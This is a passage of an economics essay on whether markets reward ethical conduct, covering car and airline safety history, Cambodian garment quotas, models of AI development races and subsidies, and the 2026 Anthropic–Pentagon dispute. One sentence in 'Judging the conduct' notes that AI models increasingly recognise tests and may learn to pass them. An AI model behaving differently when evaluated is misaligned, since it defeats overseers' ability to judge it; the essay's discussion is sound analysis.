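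Becker saw that his prediction fails when the customers are prejudiced. If white diners avoid a restaurant with Black waiters, a fair-minded owner who hires them loses sales and is the one who closes. Harry Holzer and Keith Ihlanfeldt (1998) found that employers in four American cities were more likely to hire workers of the same race as their customers, especially for jobs dealing with customers. Gavin Wright, in *Sharing the Prize* (2013), argues that many Southern restaurants and hotels refused to serve Black people because each owner feared losing white customers to competitors. The 1964 act made them all change at once, so white customers had few segregated places to go, and business generally improved. The law on filtering waste water in the earlier example worked the same way.

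### Car safety

In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 models with an unusual campaign about safety. The cars had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US government, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. Its main competitor, General Motors, advertised the power of its Chevrolets. Chevrolet pulled ahead in the winter, and by March Ford had dropped safety from its new advertisements. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to a museum's note on one of the original advertisements, *The Henry Ford's 1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

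Ronan disputes this. It was a poor year for all car makers, and Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% while the industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, and GM's stayed at 50.8%. Customers also bought the optional equipment faster than they had bought earlier novelties:

| Option | Share of Ford buyers who ordered it in its first year |
|---|---|
| Padded dashboard | 45% |
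| Automatic transmission | 25% |
| Seat belts | 11–14% |
| Tinted glass | 6% |
| Power steering | 4% |

Ford's supplier could not keep up with the orders for seat belts. GM, which had said it would not offer them, started offering them within months. Ronan also repeats a claim by Ralph Nader, a lawyer who campaigned for safer cars, that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes might put people off driving.

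These figures show that the campaign did not ruin Ford, but not that it helped. Ford's 1956 cars looked much like those of 1955, while Chevrolet's had new styling, so nobody knows how many Ford would have sold without the campaign. Between 86% and 89% of buyers declined the belts. Many believed it was safer to be thrown clear in a crash, and *The Greatest Show of Love* (University of Illinois Archives, 2022) reports that customers removed belts from their cars "in droves". The evidence suggests that a minority of buyers were willing to pay for safety, which was enough to sustain an optional extra but not to transform the market.

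Buyers who wanted a seat belt had trouble choosing one. Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, tried 39 brands in early 1956 and rejected 26. Buckles broke and stitching tore. Car makers offered some of the rejected belts, and no buyer could have spotted the defects in a showroom.

Volvo had more lasting success. In 1959 it introduced the three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, which crosses both the lap and the chest. Volvo gave up a possible competitive advantage by letting other manufacturers use the patent for free, so that they would copy the design sooner. The belt is now standard almost everywhere. Volvo still built a reputation for safety and has sold cars on it for decades, but it sells only about 1% of the world's cars. This resembles the market that Kitzmueller and Shimshack described, where responsible firms keep the customers who care but don't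 grow beyond them.

Most of the later progress came through legislation. Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in 1965, and the public learned soon afterwards that GM had hired detectives to investigate him. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set safety standards for all new cars, and seat belts became compulsory equipment. Ronan holds that Ford's retreat delayed action by almost ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. That figure assumes that people would have worn the belts, but in 1983 only about 14% of Americans did, even though their cars already had them. Wearing them became common only after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984.

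Crash test results later made safety easier for buyers to judge, and buyers could then respond quickly. The US government began publishing results in the late 1970s, and a European programme, Euro NCAP, followed in 1997. One of the first cars Euro NCAP tested, the Rover 100, did so badly that sales fell and Rover soon stopped making it.

Even well-informed buyers care mainly about the people inside their own car. Michelle White (2004) estimated from American crashes that for every fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people occurred. Drivers who buy heavier cars to protect their families therefore reward manufacturers for making cars that put everyone else on the road in more danger.

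### Airlines

Airlines seldom compete on safety, even though passengers want it, and mainstream airlines in the same region have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, finds this puzzling at first, because economic theory predicts that airlines will differ in safety as much as they can. A noticeably safer airline could charge cautious passengers more and leave the rest to its competitor, which would let both airlines avoid price competition and earn more.

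Savage's main explanation is that passengers couldn't recognise a safer airline. Suppose one airline averages one fatal crash every 10 million flights, another averages one every 20 million, and each makes a million flights a year. After ten years, there is a 37% chance that the more dangerous airline has had no fatal crash and a 39% chance that the safer one has had at least one. Inspecting training and maintenance wouldn't reliably identify the safer airline either, since even experts are unsure how much each contributes to safety. An airline that spent more on safety would have higher costs and no way to prove that it deserved a higher fare.

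When airlines talk about safety, they also remind people that planes crash. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security, before the Lockerbie bombing. GM's alleged complaint about Ford's campaign followed the same logic, that one firm's claim to be safer can drive customers away from the whole industry, including that firm.

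Airlines lose some business after crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after American crashes with the demand they would have expected otherwise. They found little or no effect before 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Savage summarises the loss as 10–15% of one month's traffic, or about 1% of a year's. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but very little compared with the total cost of a crash to society. Insurance covered most of the airline's direct costs. A study of Taiwanese crashes that Savage also describes found a larger loss, about 22% of monthly traffic for two and a half months. Competitors' traffic also fell by about 5% for a time because people avoided flying, and selection works poorly when customers leave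 careful firms along with the careless one.

Passengers seem to recognise an airline with a very bad record. The American airline ValuJet lost much of its business after a crash in 1996 killed 110 people and regulators grounded its planes. The next year it merged with a smaller company and recovered under that company's name, AirTran.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether profit affects safety, using data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The link persisted when she compared each airline only with itself over time, so it is unlikely that good management alone explains it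 by making some airlines both safer and more profitable. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample and unclear among the largest, which regulators may have watched more closely.

Rose's result supports the earlier point that spare profit pays for good conduct, though later work complicates it. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes an analysis of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines had more accidents when their profits were close to their recent level than when they were well above or well below it. This may be because managers who can almost reach a target are the most tempted to make small cuts. Neither study shows that safer airlines win customers, which the selection argument requires.

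Even so, flying has become extremely safe. Airlines all benefit when passengers trust flying, and pilots share the risk of a crash. But the US government has also set minimum standards since the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which the young industry wanted because the public was afraid to fly. Flying is more dangerous where regulators are weaker. For 2000 to 2007, Savage cites a risk of death per flight of about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditionally rich countries and about 1 in 800,000 on those from the least developed ones. Countries with weak regulators are also poorer and more dangerous in other ways, so regulation is only part of the explanation.

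### Who benefited and what buyers could see

The cases look more consistent when sorted by whether buyers personally benefited from the conduct and whether they could see it.

| Conduct | Did the buyer benefit? | Could the buyer see it? | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prices | Yes | Yes | Copying |
| Pure cocoa | Yes | Once chemists had tested it | Cadbury's growth, then law |
| Sugar without slavery | No | Only by trusting the seller | Law |
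| Fair hiring | No, and some customers objected | Only for staff they met | Partly competition, then law |
| Safer cars | Yes, but people outside the car might not | The equipment, but not how well it worked | Some copying, then law and crash ratings |
| Safer flights | Yes | Hardly | Law and the industry's shared interest |

Fixed prices are the only practice in the table that spread widely without help from the law, and the only one with a plain yes in both columns. Personal benefit alone was not enough, since drivers left their seat belts unworn. Where the benefit went mainly to other people, as with avoiding slave-grown sugar, some buyers made real sacrifices, but too few did to change how producers behaved.

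Fair hiring is an exception to this pattern because the pressure came from costs rather than customers. Competition worked against prejudiced employers to the extent that prejudice raised their costs. The AI equivalent would be a safety practice that makes a model cheaper to build or run, which developers would adopt even if nobody was monitoring them.

Outsiders can more easily show buyers how a seller behaves than make good behavior benefit those buyers. Chemists' tests of cocoa and crash tests of cars showed buyers what they were getting, and sellers responded in both cases. West Indian slavery did not harm the people who put its sugar in their tea, and no test could have changed that. Buyers who cared about slavery had the most effect when they petitioned for a law that applied to every seller.

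These cases are famous partly because they ended in a law or a scandal. Historians probably write less about practices that spread quietly through competition, as fixed prices did, so the table may understate how often markets produce ethical conduct without a law requiring it.

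## Giving one AI developer an advantage tied to its conduct

Giving an AI developer an advantage for good conduct can sometimes make it profitable to protect strangers, even if the developer's customers ignore them. A test of sugar could not have supplied such a reward, because it would not have made tea drinkers benefit from the end of slavery. This version of premise 2 doesn't require customers to care about conduct, but whoever gives the advantage must care about it and be able to recognise it.

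### How a race differs from an ordinary market

A careful baker who loses customers this year can win them back next year. Some people expect that a careful AI developer may not get that chance, because the first company to build a sufficiently capable system might take most of the profits and keep its rivals from ever catching up. A developer that finished a month behind could lose almost everything. If the winner then caused a disaster, the more careful developers would suffer along with everyone else.

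*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

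When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

and the leader can safely choose s = Δ / e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

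Suppose e is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the second team's is 0.6. The lead is 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If an outside party adds 0.2 to the leader's capability, the risk falls to 50%. If it adds 0.2 to the second team's capability instead, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Helping the second team makes the race safer only if that team gains more than 0.6, enough to put it further ahead than the leader had been. Giving an advantage to an ethical developer that has fallen behind could therefore do harm unless the advantage is very large.

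More competitors also make the race more dangerous. With e at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If two teams knew neither their own capability nor each other's, the risk would be only 50%, because neither could tell that its rival was close.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how conduct spreads when developers copy successful rivals. In the model, unsafe developers work faster than safe ones by a factor s, which is 1.5 in the main example. They always beat a safe rival to the prize, but they may lose everything in an accident they cause.

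If the prize is large and close, developers can all become unsafe even though they would do better if they all stayed safe. Suppose a safe team takes one unit of time to finish the race, an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast, and an unsafe winner has a 60% chance of losing the prize in an accident. Two safe developers each expect half a prize per unit of time, while two unsafe developers each expect 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one expects 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and its rival gets nothing. A developer that is equally likely to meet either kind therefore expects 0.45 if it is unsafe and 0.25 if it is safe, so others copy the unsafe developers and the whole industry becomes unsafe.

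The trap exists when the chance of an accident is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between 33% and 78% in this example. Above that range, fear of accidents is enough to make developers act safely. Below it, developers do better if everyone acts unsafely, counting only their own gains and losses. If the prize is far away, the income from each step matters more than winning, and safe conduct often spreads without help.

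So much depends on whether AI has a prize of this kind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that the first company may get patents, scarce chips and customers who are reluctant to switch. But a follower can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that followers usually do better. The race may also never end, in which case developers have to keep hurrying to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small.

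In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize. In his model, three developers race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. He starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the final stretch of the race lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If the developers chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, the final stretch would take 69 months and the risk of catastrophe would be 6%.

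The developers go faster when they decide separately, because arriving early improves their chance of the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, the risk would fall to 12%. If each developer still competed for the prize but counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would be 33%. These figures come from a scenario in which Gan chose the value of arriving early so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed. With a starting risk of 25%, he attributes less than half of the excess risk to the prize. Still, the model gives a reason to think that changing how developers win could greatly reduce the risk.

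### Paying for care

A simple contest illustrates the difference between rewarding good conduct and simply helping a good developer. A careful developer with a speed of 1 and a hasty one with a speed of 1.25 compete for one prize. Each one's chance of winning is its speed divided by their combined speed.

A careful developer wins 1 / 2.25, or 44%, of the time against a hasty rival, compared with 50% if it were hasty too. The table shows how different advantages change the choice between being careful and being hasty.

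| Advantage given to the developer | Chance of winning with care | Chance of winning with haste | Effect of choosing care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 50% | −6 points |
| 25% more speed, only if careful | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% more speed, only if careful | 55% | 50% | +5 points |
| Ten times the speed, whatever it does | 89% | 91% | −2 points |

A 25% bonus for care exactly offsets the advantage of haste, and a larger bonus makes care the better strategy. The unconditional tenfold lead makes the developer almost certain to win even if it is careful, but it would still win slightly more often by being hasty.

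A developer that fears accidents may choose care if care barely lowers its chance of winning. If haste carries some risk of losing the prize after winning it, a developer without an advantage will choose care only when that risk is above 11%. With the tenfold lead, it will choose care when the risk is above about 2%. But a developer that ignores risks to other people may still choose haste, and the lead gives it no reason to refuse a contract like the ministry's.

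The strongest arrangement would combine the two. If the giver would withdraw a hasty developer's tenfold lead, haste would cut that developer's chance of winning from 89% to 50%. The threat works only if the giver can detect the haste and is willing to act.

A bonus could also be open to every developer. If it were above 25%, each developer would do best by being careful, whatever its rival did. Ethical conduct would then spread by copying, and no developer would need to outgrow the others. But two careful developers with the bonus would move at least as fast as two hasty ones without it. If speed is dangerous in itself, as in Gan's model, it would be better to reward care with something else, such as guaranteed contracts.

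### A subsidy large enough to end the race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined what happens when someone sells computing power to one developer more cheaply than to its rivals. Developers divide their computing power between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. As in the contest above, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A disaster costs every developer something, whoever causes it. The odds that a developer avoids one are

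s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here X is the computing power the developer uses for safety, p is its performance, A is the productivity of safety research, and α is how strongly safety responds to X. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

Their most striking result is that a large enough discount on computing power for one developer can bring the chance of avoiding a disaster arbitrarily close to 100%. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend the cheap computing power on safety instead of performance. The developer doesn't need to be unusually ethical to do this, because a disaster would hurt it too.

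A modest discount can instead make a disaster more likely. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that θ is 1.5. If a developer responds to a discount by doubling the computing power it uses for each, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 1.5 × 0.5), or about 0.84. The odds fall by about 16% because the added performance raises the risk by more than the added safety lowers it. They improve again only when the discount is so large that rivals can no longer compete.

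The most safety-conscious developer may not be the best one to give the discount to. Jensen and colleagues find that, if only the winner's system can cause a disaster, it is better to help a developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. If their views differ only slightly, helping the more cautious one often reduces safety. If the difference is that one developer fears disaster more, it is often safer to subsidise the other, because the more fearful one will cut fewer corners anyway.

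These results depend on strong assumptions. Computing power is the only input, each developer decides once with full knowledge of the others, and no new competitor can enter. The prize has a fixed size, so once a developer is sure to win, it gains nothing from making its system more capable. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their main result would not strictly hold if developers also valued performance for its own sake. Real developers earn more from better models, so even one with no serious rival would have some reason to keep improving its models. The claims also rest on computer calculations for many combinations of values, not on a general proof.

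The discount is also unconditional. Jensen and colleagues leave contracts that exchange cheap computing power for a promise of safety to future research. Their main result therefore supports giving one developer an overwhelming lead, but it doesn't show that the lead would reward ethical conduct.

Gan reaches a similar result by denying every developer an advantage. If all developers published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Both approaches remove the contest, one by making its outcome certain and the other by making a lead impossible. Gan notes that publication is delayed in practice, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read the results.

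Rivals that fall behind may also respond by developing AI less safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants to play a game where each repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned the player more immediately, but it raised their risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

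Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers had expected both to matter. They then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of position in the race was weak and depended on how the researchers analysed the data, so it needs a new test. If it is real, a modest advantage for one developer could make that developer more careful and its rivals less careful. That is especially worrying if any developer, not only the winner, can cause a disaster.

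### Who underinvests in everyday safety

Most AI failures are much smaller than the disasters in these models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers problems such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. In the paper, one AI developer supplies a model to several competing companies, which bear the cost when it fails. The developer can train the model to be safer for everyone, and each company can add its own training.

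Tsoy finds that the competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Having fewer accidents lowers a company's costs and helps it take business from the others, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers move between companies. The developer, however, may invest too little.

Suppose $1.2 million of extra training would save ten companies $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the developer can recover only half of that through higher fees, it would lose $200,000 by providing the training. The companies would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates its fee separately and none wants to pay the others' share.

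A subsidy to the developer could solve this problem, and Tsoy suggests that a regulator could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards would also increase investment, but very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its companies care about accidents only when they lose money from them. It therefore explains why even selfish customers may get less safety than they want, while people outside the transaction depend on fines or other rules.

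### Ways to confer an advantage

Several groups could give an AI developer an advantage that depends on its conduct.

| Instrument | Who could offer it | What a careful developer would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or earlier computing power | Cloud companies, chip makers, governments | Speed |
| Preference in public contracts | Governments | Revenue |
| Conditional licences | Regulators | Permission to sell models that careless rivals may not sell |
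| Pledges to work only for careful developers | Engineers and researchers | Staff |
| A promise to stop competing and help | Rival developers | Fewer rivals, and their expertise |

Computing power is probably the easiest advantage to adjust, because cloud companies already give some developers special terms, though often for commercial reasons. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI and Alphabet as an investor in Anthropic. A cloud company that owns part of a developer has little reason to charge that developer more for behaving badly.

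The promise to help a rival comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. The company committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did, and to start assisting that project instead. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the contest above, this would raise a careful developer's chance of winning from 44% to 100%, a bigger advantage than any subsidy in the table. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, at the point when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

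Developers could also help one another on a smaller scale. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) extended their race model so that safe developers could speed up other safe developers as a reward, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, or slow down unsafe ones as a punishment, for example by reporting them. Either action slows the developer that takes it. In several scenarios, rewards made development both faster and safer. Punishment could also make it safer, but it sometimes suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the developers overall.

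A licence could work through a voluntary promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers that can agree with a rival to act safely and face a penalty if they break the agreement. Developers that make no promise face no penalty, but safe developers stop acting safely when competing with them. This arrangement made conduct safer in the trap described earlier without discouraging risk-taking where the danger was low. The result suggests that a government could offer benefits to developers that accept binding conditions and let others decline both the benefits and the conditions.

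The effect of a reward also depends on which conduct earns it. Gan discusses the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, making every developer raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Developers undo some of the benefit by racing faster, and a common limit on speed would bring the risk down to about 4%. If a giver rewarded only safety research, developers might likewise race faster and undo some of the benefit.

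### Cambodia's garment quotas

Governments have tied a commercial advantage to ethical conduct before. In 1999, when the United States used quotas to limit clothing imports from poorer countries, it signed a textile agreement with Cambodia. The agreement let Cambodia's quotas grow by up to an extra 14% a year if working conditions in its garment industry substantially complied with the country's labour law and international standards. This incentive didn't depend on American shoppers knowing or caring how the factories treated their workers.

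The bonus depended on working conditions across the whole industry, so a factory that mistreated its workers could profit from the good conduct of others. Cambodia addressed this by requiring exporting factories to accept inspections. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, began the inspections in 2001 and published the names of factories that failed to fix problems. The United States refused the first bonus after finding that conditions fell short, and granted later bonuses as conditions improved. Employment in the industry roughly tripled between 1998 and 2004, though it was already growing quickly and better access to the American market would have helped it anyway.

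The quota system ended worldwide at the start of 2005, and the bonus ended with it. The inspections continued, but in late 2006 the agency stopped naming individual factories. Using the inspection records, Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown, Rajeev Dehejia and Raymond Robertson (2012) found that improvement slowed after the naming stopped, but compliance didn't fall back to where it had started. Factories that supplied brands with a reputation to protect tended to comply more.

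A 2013 report by a Stanford law clinic and the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour rights group, was much more critical. It argued that the programme had done little for wages, job security or the right to organise since the quotas ended, partly because of the secrecy. The agency started naming factories again in 2014, and Robertson (2020) found that compliance rose afterwards.

Cambodia's experience suggests that a conferred advantage can improve conduct and that some of the improvement can outlast the advantage. However, the quota bonus, inspections and publicity all operated at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The factories were selling to foreign brands that feared a scandal, so an earned advantage may have replaced part of the conferred one.

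### Judging the conduct

AI models are harder to inspect than factories. A factory inspector can see a locked fire exit and check whether the payroll includes overtime, but AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and rewarding developers for passing results may only produce models that are good at passing tests.

The judges also need a reason to look carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines a proposal under which private regulators would compete to oversee AI companies and governments would set the regulators' targets. If a government pays these regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator with excellent tests deters companies from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then stops paying for good tests, and the companies notice and start neglecting safety again.

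Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have found. A good regulator can then earn a living by deterring unsafe conduct. But someone has to discover what the regulators missed, so the government still needs its own experts.

The companies would also choose their own regulators, who might compete by being lenient, as New York's emissions garages did. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient regulator than any driver had to look for a lenient garage. A government could avoid this by assigning the regulators itself.

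### Taking the advantage away

The threat of losing an advantage deters cheating in the same way as the threat of losing customers. Suppose an advantage is worth $100 million a year to a developer, the interest rate is 10%, and each year there is a 10% chance that the giver discovers any cheating and permanently withdraws the advantage. By the formula in the section on how ethical conduct can pay, the expected loss from cheating is 0.1 × $100 million / 0.1, or $100 million, so the threat deters any cheating that saves less than that in a year. If the giver would act on only one discovery in five, the expected loss falls to $20 million, and the threat deters only cheating that saves less than $20 million in a year.

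Whoever grants a benefit has good reason to hesitate before withdrawing it, because doing so often hurts people who did nothing wrong. In 2020 the European Union restored tariffs on about a fifth of its imports from Cambodia because of political repression and violations of labour rights. The tariffs put garment workers' jobs at risk. If hospitals and government offices depended on a favoured AI developer, cutting off its computing power would interrupt their work.

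Some advantages also can't be taken back. A government can stop a discount, but the developer keeps the model it has already trained and the customers and staff it attracted. A threat to withdraw the advantage would be more credible if the giver provided it in small instalments and kept a second developer ready to take over. But keeping a strong second developer would prevent the overwhelming lead that Jensen and colleagues' main result depends on.

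### A winner without rivals

If the subsidy works as Jensen and colleagues describe, the favoured developer ends up with no serious competitors. Customers and engineers who object to its conduct then have no comparable firm to move to. Market selection also stops, because the covariance between growth and conduct in the Price equation is zero when only one firm is left. Average conduct can then change only if that firm's conduct changes, so the argument would depend entirely on premise 5, that the conduct survives the firm's growth.

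This could happen without a subsidy. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly, because training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer costs little. They see a possible safety benefit, since a company with few rivals is under less pressure to release products quickly and may bear more of the losses its mistakes cause. Askell and colleagues also note that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed the further it is ahead of the next company.

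A developer in less of a hurry may still behave badly in other ways. A monopolist might test its models thoroughly and still overcharge hospitals, hide its faults or sell the ministry the tool for unmasking journalists' sources. Vipra and Korinek warn that a dominant company may also gain influence over the officials who regulate it. They recommend regulating the leading developers somewhat like water or electricity companies, with rules on prices, quality and access. Regulation would then replace competition as a check on the company, and the result would depend on how well the regulators did their job. A company can also set up internal safeguards, as Anthropic has done with a trust that helps choose its board, but the giver cannot rely on safeguards that the company could change.

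The giver's priorities can also change. A cloud company might stop rewarding safety when it launches a competing model, and a new government might have different ideas about ethical conduct. The interior ministry that wanted to find journalists' sources is the kind of institution that could run such a scheme, and it might prefer to reward the developer that took its contract. Governments can also penalise restraint, as the Pentagon did when it took action against Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused its demands. Published criteria, independent judges and several givers would make such a reversal harder, though a government that controlled the largest contracts could still outweigh the others.

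## Whether AI customers, staff and investors have rewarded ethical conduct

In 2026 a real dispute resembled the story of the ministry's contract. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude in two ways that the law allowed, OpenAI took the work, and newspapers reported it. The responses of customers, staff and investors are the best available test of an earned advantage among AI companies.

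### The Pentagon dispute

The Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July. In September the department insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

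Talks broke down at the end of February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label more often applied to foreign adversaries. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced a deal hours later to provide models for classified military networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement still gave the military wide discretion, including to surveil US citizens. Within days Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording that explicitly barred domestic surveillance.

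On 4 March the Pentagon made its label official. Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence contractors now have to certify that they don't use Claude in military work, though they can use it elsewhere. The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

A federal judge in California ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could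 reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

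If the September ruling stands, a developer that builds ethical limits into its models can lose defence business, however good its reasons. It can also lose sales to contractors who would rather use one AI system for all their work than keep a separate one for military work. Its losses could be larger than in the story of the ministry's contract, where the developer gave up only that contract.

### What users did that weekend

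QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott OpenAI, had already started earlier in the year, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to a political group that supports Trump. After the Pentagon deal, the organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. Their count includes people who shared a message or signed up on a website as well as those who cancelled a subscription, so it is a poor measure of how much revenue OpenAI lost.

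Companies that track apps and business spending provide better evidence. The table gives the estimates collected in Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads*.

| Measure | Source of the estimate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| App downloads on 1 March, with change from the day before | Similarweb | 185,510 (+69%) | 312,210 (+4%) |
| US uninstalls after the deal | Sensor Tower | No figure | +295% |
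| Positive sentiment out of 100, before and after the deal | Pulsar | 61.2 to 63.9 | 55.5 to 49.3 |
| US share among the seven largest chatbot apps, August 2025 to February 2026 | Apptopia | 1.5% to 4% | 57% to 42% |
| Share of AI-buying businesses that use the company, March 2026 | Ramp | 56% (29% a year earlier) | 84% (slightly down since 2025) |

Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT. Given the timing, the dispute probably contributed. Anthropic said its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, though that period includes several weeks before the refusal.

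The percentages make the reaction look larger than it was. Claude's downloads rose by about 76,000 from one day to the next, while ChatGPT had about 900 million users and its downloads also rose slightly. A 295% rise in uninstalls means that almost four times as many people as usual deleted the app, but Digiday doesn't give the usual number. If one user in a thousand deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, OpenAI would have lost about an additional 0.3% of its users each day the increase lasted.

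Pulsar's figures also suggest that people punished OpenAI more than they rewarded Anthropic. The gap between the two companies' scores widened by 8.9 points, of which 6.2 came from OpenAI's fall and 2.7 from Anthropic's rise. In the selection argument, punishing a careless firm can help an ethical one only if the people who leave the first move to the second, and they might instead choose a third company or stop using chatbots.

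Google seems to have gained most from ChatGPT's earlier decline. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of the US chatbot market fell by 15 percentage points, while Google's Gemini gained 12 points and Claude gained 2.5. Almost all of this happened before the Pentagon dispute, and Google had not refused anything comparable.

Claude was also rising in the app rankings before the dispute. It ranked 131st among free iPhone apps on 30 January and spent most of February in the top 20. During those weeks Anthropic released a new model and ran a Super Bowl advertisement mocking OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT. The refusal may have moved Claude from the top 20 to first place, but it can't explain the earlier rise from 131st.

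### Did the refusal pay for itself?

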